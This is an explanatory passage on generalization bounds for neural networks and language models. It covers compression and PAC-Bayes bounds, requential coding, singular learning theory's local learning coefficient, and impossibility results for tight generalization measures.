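*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied a standard compression procedure to networks of practical size. The ImageNet network compressed to 358 kilobytes, which gave an error bound of 96.5 percent. This was barely informative, since random guessing among 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9 percent, and the paper describes its bounds as "far from tight". It also estimates that if better compression fitted a network with 90 percent training accuracy and 70 percent test accuracy into 30 kilobytes, the Occam formula would limit its error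 to about 36 percent, close to the actual error of 30 percent.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the description shorter by restricting training itself. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is here a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of adjustable numbers. A random seed is enough to reproduce θ₀ and P, so the file only has to contain w. They rounded the entries of w to a few learned values and gave common values shorter codes. A list of 1,000 numbers at 2 bits each, for example, takes about 2,000 bits plus a small table of the values. Their best description of a network for MNIST digits took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits.

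The table gives upper bounds on the error, in percent. The "pretrained" column is for networks that started from weights learned on a different dataset, with those weights included in the prior.

| Dataset | 2018 | 2022 | 2022, pretrained | 2022, prior from part of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.6 | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
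| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 96.5 | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column are much tighter, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that these bounds explain little. To get them, the researchers trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on that network and applied the bound to the remaining data. The bound covers only the change from this first network to the final one, and nearly all the learning can happen before that. In the extreme case, the network doesn't change after the first stage, and the remaining data is just a held-out test set.

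A held-out set gives a tight bound under the Occam formula because the network is fixed before we look at the held-out images, so K = 0. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the true error is at most 1.2 points above the held-out error, but the bound doesn't explain why the network performs well.

### Language models

The bounds require a loss with an upper limit, but a language model's loss has none, because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Researchers solve this by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform random guessing over the V possible tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α), which is about 13 nats for V = 50,000 and α = 0.1.

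The tokens in a document depend on each other, so they aren't independent examples. The first non-vacuous bounds for language models therefore used whole documents as examples. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, the models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used a theorem that allows each token to depend on the ones before it, so they could count all 1.2 trillion tokens in a training set as data points. They got non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, by rounding the weights to between 2 and 4 bits after ordinary training. At 2 bits per weight, the square-root term is about 0.2, and they multiply this term by the range of the loss.

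The guarantee limits the average loss we would get if we kept each context in the training text and drew a new next token, but it doesn't limit the loss on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still a demanding test, because many different tokens can follow most contexts. They estimated this average loss for GPT-2 models of various sizes, and it had a correlation of 97.9 percent with accuracy on other tasks.

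A tighter bound on the same quantity comes from Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. For a model with N weights stored at b bits each and D training tokens, the gap is at most

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss, with C ≈ (N/D) · b ln 2.

Here Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the rounding loss is the increase in training loss from storing the weights less precisely. The largest term grows with C instead of √C, which makes the bound tighter because C is small. Finzi and colleagues put the total at about 1.8 nats per token in a typical case with 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and V = 50,000. Adding a training loss of about 2 nats gives a limit of 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. A gap of 1.8 nats is still large, since it allows the typical probability of the correct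 token to fall to a sixth of its value in training.

If developers increase N and D together, as the Chinchilla law recommends, and the number of bits per weight is fixed, C stays the same. C falls only if the description grows more slowly than the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) achieves this by describing how to train a model instead of listing its weights.

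The method compresses a "student" model using a "teacher" model trained on real text. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. The teacher's probabilities determine which batch to accept, so that the accepted text looks like a sample from the teacher. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only its number. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the random seed and the list of numbers can repeat the training without the teacher.

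Each step takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits to encode, which is few when the two models nearly agree. Suppose the next token is either "yes" or "no", and the student gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 while the teacher gives it 3/4. Recording the actual token would take 1 bit. Selecting a token with the teacher's probabilities takes about 0.19 bits, plus an overhead that becomes negligible when a batch contains many tokens.

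With 20 training tokens per weight, the description takes about 1 bit per weight. Finzi and colleagues' formula, with V = 50,000 and Σ = 0.1, then limits the gap to about 0.66 nats. At 4 bits per weight, the limit would be 2.1 nats even if rounding the weights did not raise the loss. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models need fewer bits per weight, so the bound tightens with scale. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, which matches the gradual overfitting seen on repeated data.

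These bounds apply to the student, not to the teacher or to an ordinary model trained directly on real text. Producing the file can also take exponentially long, so Qiu and colleagues calculated its length without producing it. This is enough because the bound only requires that a short description exists. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this line of work to models trained with rewards for answers that can be checked automatically.

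### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory that Watanabe developed, also measures how precisely we have to specify the weights. Consider all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly like

ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss w², the allowed range is 2√ε wide, so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, it is much wider, and λ = 1/4. In an ordinary model with p independent parameters, λ = p/2, so 2λ is another effective number of parameters. The weight with loss w⁴ counts as half a parameter here, whereas the earlier count based on curvature gives it zero.

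Under the theory's assumptions, the expected loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss at the minimum and ν is a second quantity that describes random fluctuations.

Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that a preference for low λ doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, because a function with low λ isn't necessarily simple. He describes a polynomial model with 15 parameters, some of which multiply each other, so that many different settings give x⁴. By his argument, the model would be biased toward x⁴ over simpler functions that fit the data equally well.

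Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, replied that he wasn't sure how the coefficients compare in this example, but agreed that such models exist. In his view, λ measures how much extra information it takes to refine nearly correct weights within a given model, not the length of the shortest program. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how models with too many parameters can generalize at all. But he agrees with Skalse that it doesn't explain why neural networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on real data. Both expect λ to correlate with simplicity in neural networks.

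### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that no formula can give a bound close to the true error for every network in the overparameterized setting, where the training set is too small to determine the right function. Their result covers any formula that uses only the training set, the trained model and the set of functions the model comes from.

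Suppose that an architecture can shatter a set of 100,000 images, and that we train on 50,000 of them. We get a network h that fits every training label. Now compare two situations:

- The labels of all 100,000 images came from h, and the training algorithm returns h whenever h fits the data. The true error is 0.
- The labels are random, and the algorithm picked h at random from the functions that fit the training data. On the other 50,000 images, h is wrong about half the time, so the true error over the whole set is about 25 percent.

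The training set and the trained network can be identical in both situations, so any such formula gives the same answer in both. A valid upper bound must therefore be at least about 25 percent, which is far too high if the labels came from h. An estimate that isn't required to be an upper bound must still be wrong by at least about 12.5 points in at least one of the two situations.

In general, for VC dimension d and n training examples, with n at most d/2, the unavoidable inaccuracy is about (d − n)/(4d). Any estimate that works for simple algorithms like the one that prefers h fails on roughly half of all combinations of a labelling and an algorithm that fits the training data. This goes beyond Nagarajan and Kolter's theoretical result, which concerns only bounds based on uniform convergence. Gastpar and colleagues believe their theorem covers norm, margin and sharpness bounds and some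 compression bounds, but they acknowledge that others may disagree.

### The trade-off between learning and estimating

The two situations above involve different algorithms, so the formula might work better if it also used a complete description of the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues proved that this helps only if the algorithm loses some ability to learn.

Their main example uses parity functions, which add up certain bits of the input and output 1 if the total is odd. Suppose that inputs have two bits, and the only training example is 11 with the label 1. The functions "first bit" and "second bit" both fit this example. Suppose also that the algorithm returns "first bit" whenever both fit. Its error is 0 if "first bit" is the true function, but if the true function is "second bit", it is wrong on 01 and 10, half of all inputs. Knowing exactly how the algorithm works isn't enough to determine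 the error, because it returns the same function in both cases.

The preference lets the algorithm learn some functions from very little data. It also makes the algorithm's success hard to verify, because data from other functions can look the same. By contrast, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns one fixed function learns nothing, but its training error is a good estimate of its true error.

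In a version of the problem with 11 classes, the true error is either 0 or about 91 percent. Gastpar and colleagues proved that for algorithms with this kind of preference, no estimator can guarantee more than about a 60 percent chance of coming within 45 percentage points of the true error. Choosing between 0 and 91 percent by coin toss succeeds half the time. These functions are artificial, but some neural networks can learn suitable sets of parity functions by gradient descent, so the theorem applies to those networks.

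To get a tight bound despite these results, one can either state which sources of data the bound is meant for or assume that the algorithm can't learn function classes like these. Compression bounds in effect specify the sources through their choice of code. They are valid for any source of data, but are tight only when the learned function has a short description in the chosen code.

Compression bounds are useful only when the labels follow patterns that networks can represent briefly. There are about 2^166,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, but fewer than 2^5,001 functions have descriptions of at most 5,000 bits, so these functions can fit less than one in 2^160,000 of the possible labellings. The bounds work on real images because their labels do follow such patterns. If we reassigned the labels at random, the bounds would still be valid but almost certainly useless.

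### Explaining or certifying

Wilson believes these bounds already explain much of what seemed mysterious about deep learning, and writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He argues that a large network can represent functions that fit noise, but the bound depends on the function it learns. If that function fits the data and compresses well, its true error must be low. The size of the set of functions doesn't matter, as long as the prior favours the simple ones.

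Lotfi and colleagues found support for this in 2022 when they compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one on CIFAR-10, each with 500,000 weights. The convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. Its advantage disappeared when they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutional networks use. With shuffled labels, the bounds on error were 100 percent for both networks. The bounds changed in the same direction as generalization, even though the number of weights stayed the same.

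The bounds are too loose, however, to explain the size of the error. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) notes that even the best ones are significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. They can also rank networks wrongly, as Zhang and Louis found. For example, Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds gave better guarantees for smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalize better. Qiu and colleagues' method removes this bias, at least for the student networks it trains. A network can generalize well even when nobody has found a short description of it, so a poor bound may only mean that the compression method is poor.

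A more basic objection is that the bounds assume the network is compressible. They imply that a compressible network with low training error will do well on new data, but not that training will find one. Finzi and colleagues say their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Skalse's answer, suggested by the random-weight experiments of Valle-Pérez and colleagues, is that most weight settings produce simple functions and training largely preserves this bias toward simplicity. Wilson likewise sees a bias toward simple solutions as the main reason large models generalize. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an explanation of generalization has to include where that bias comes from.
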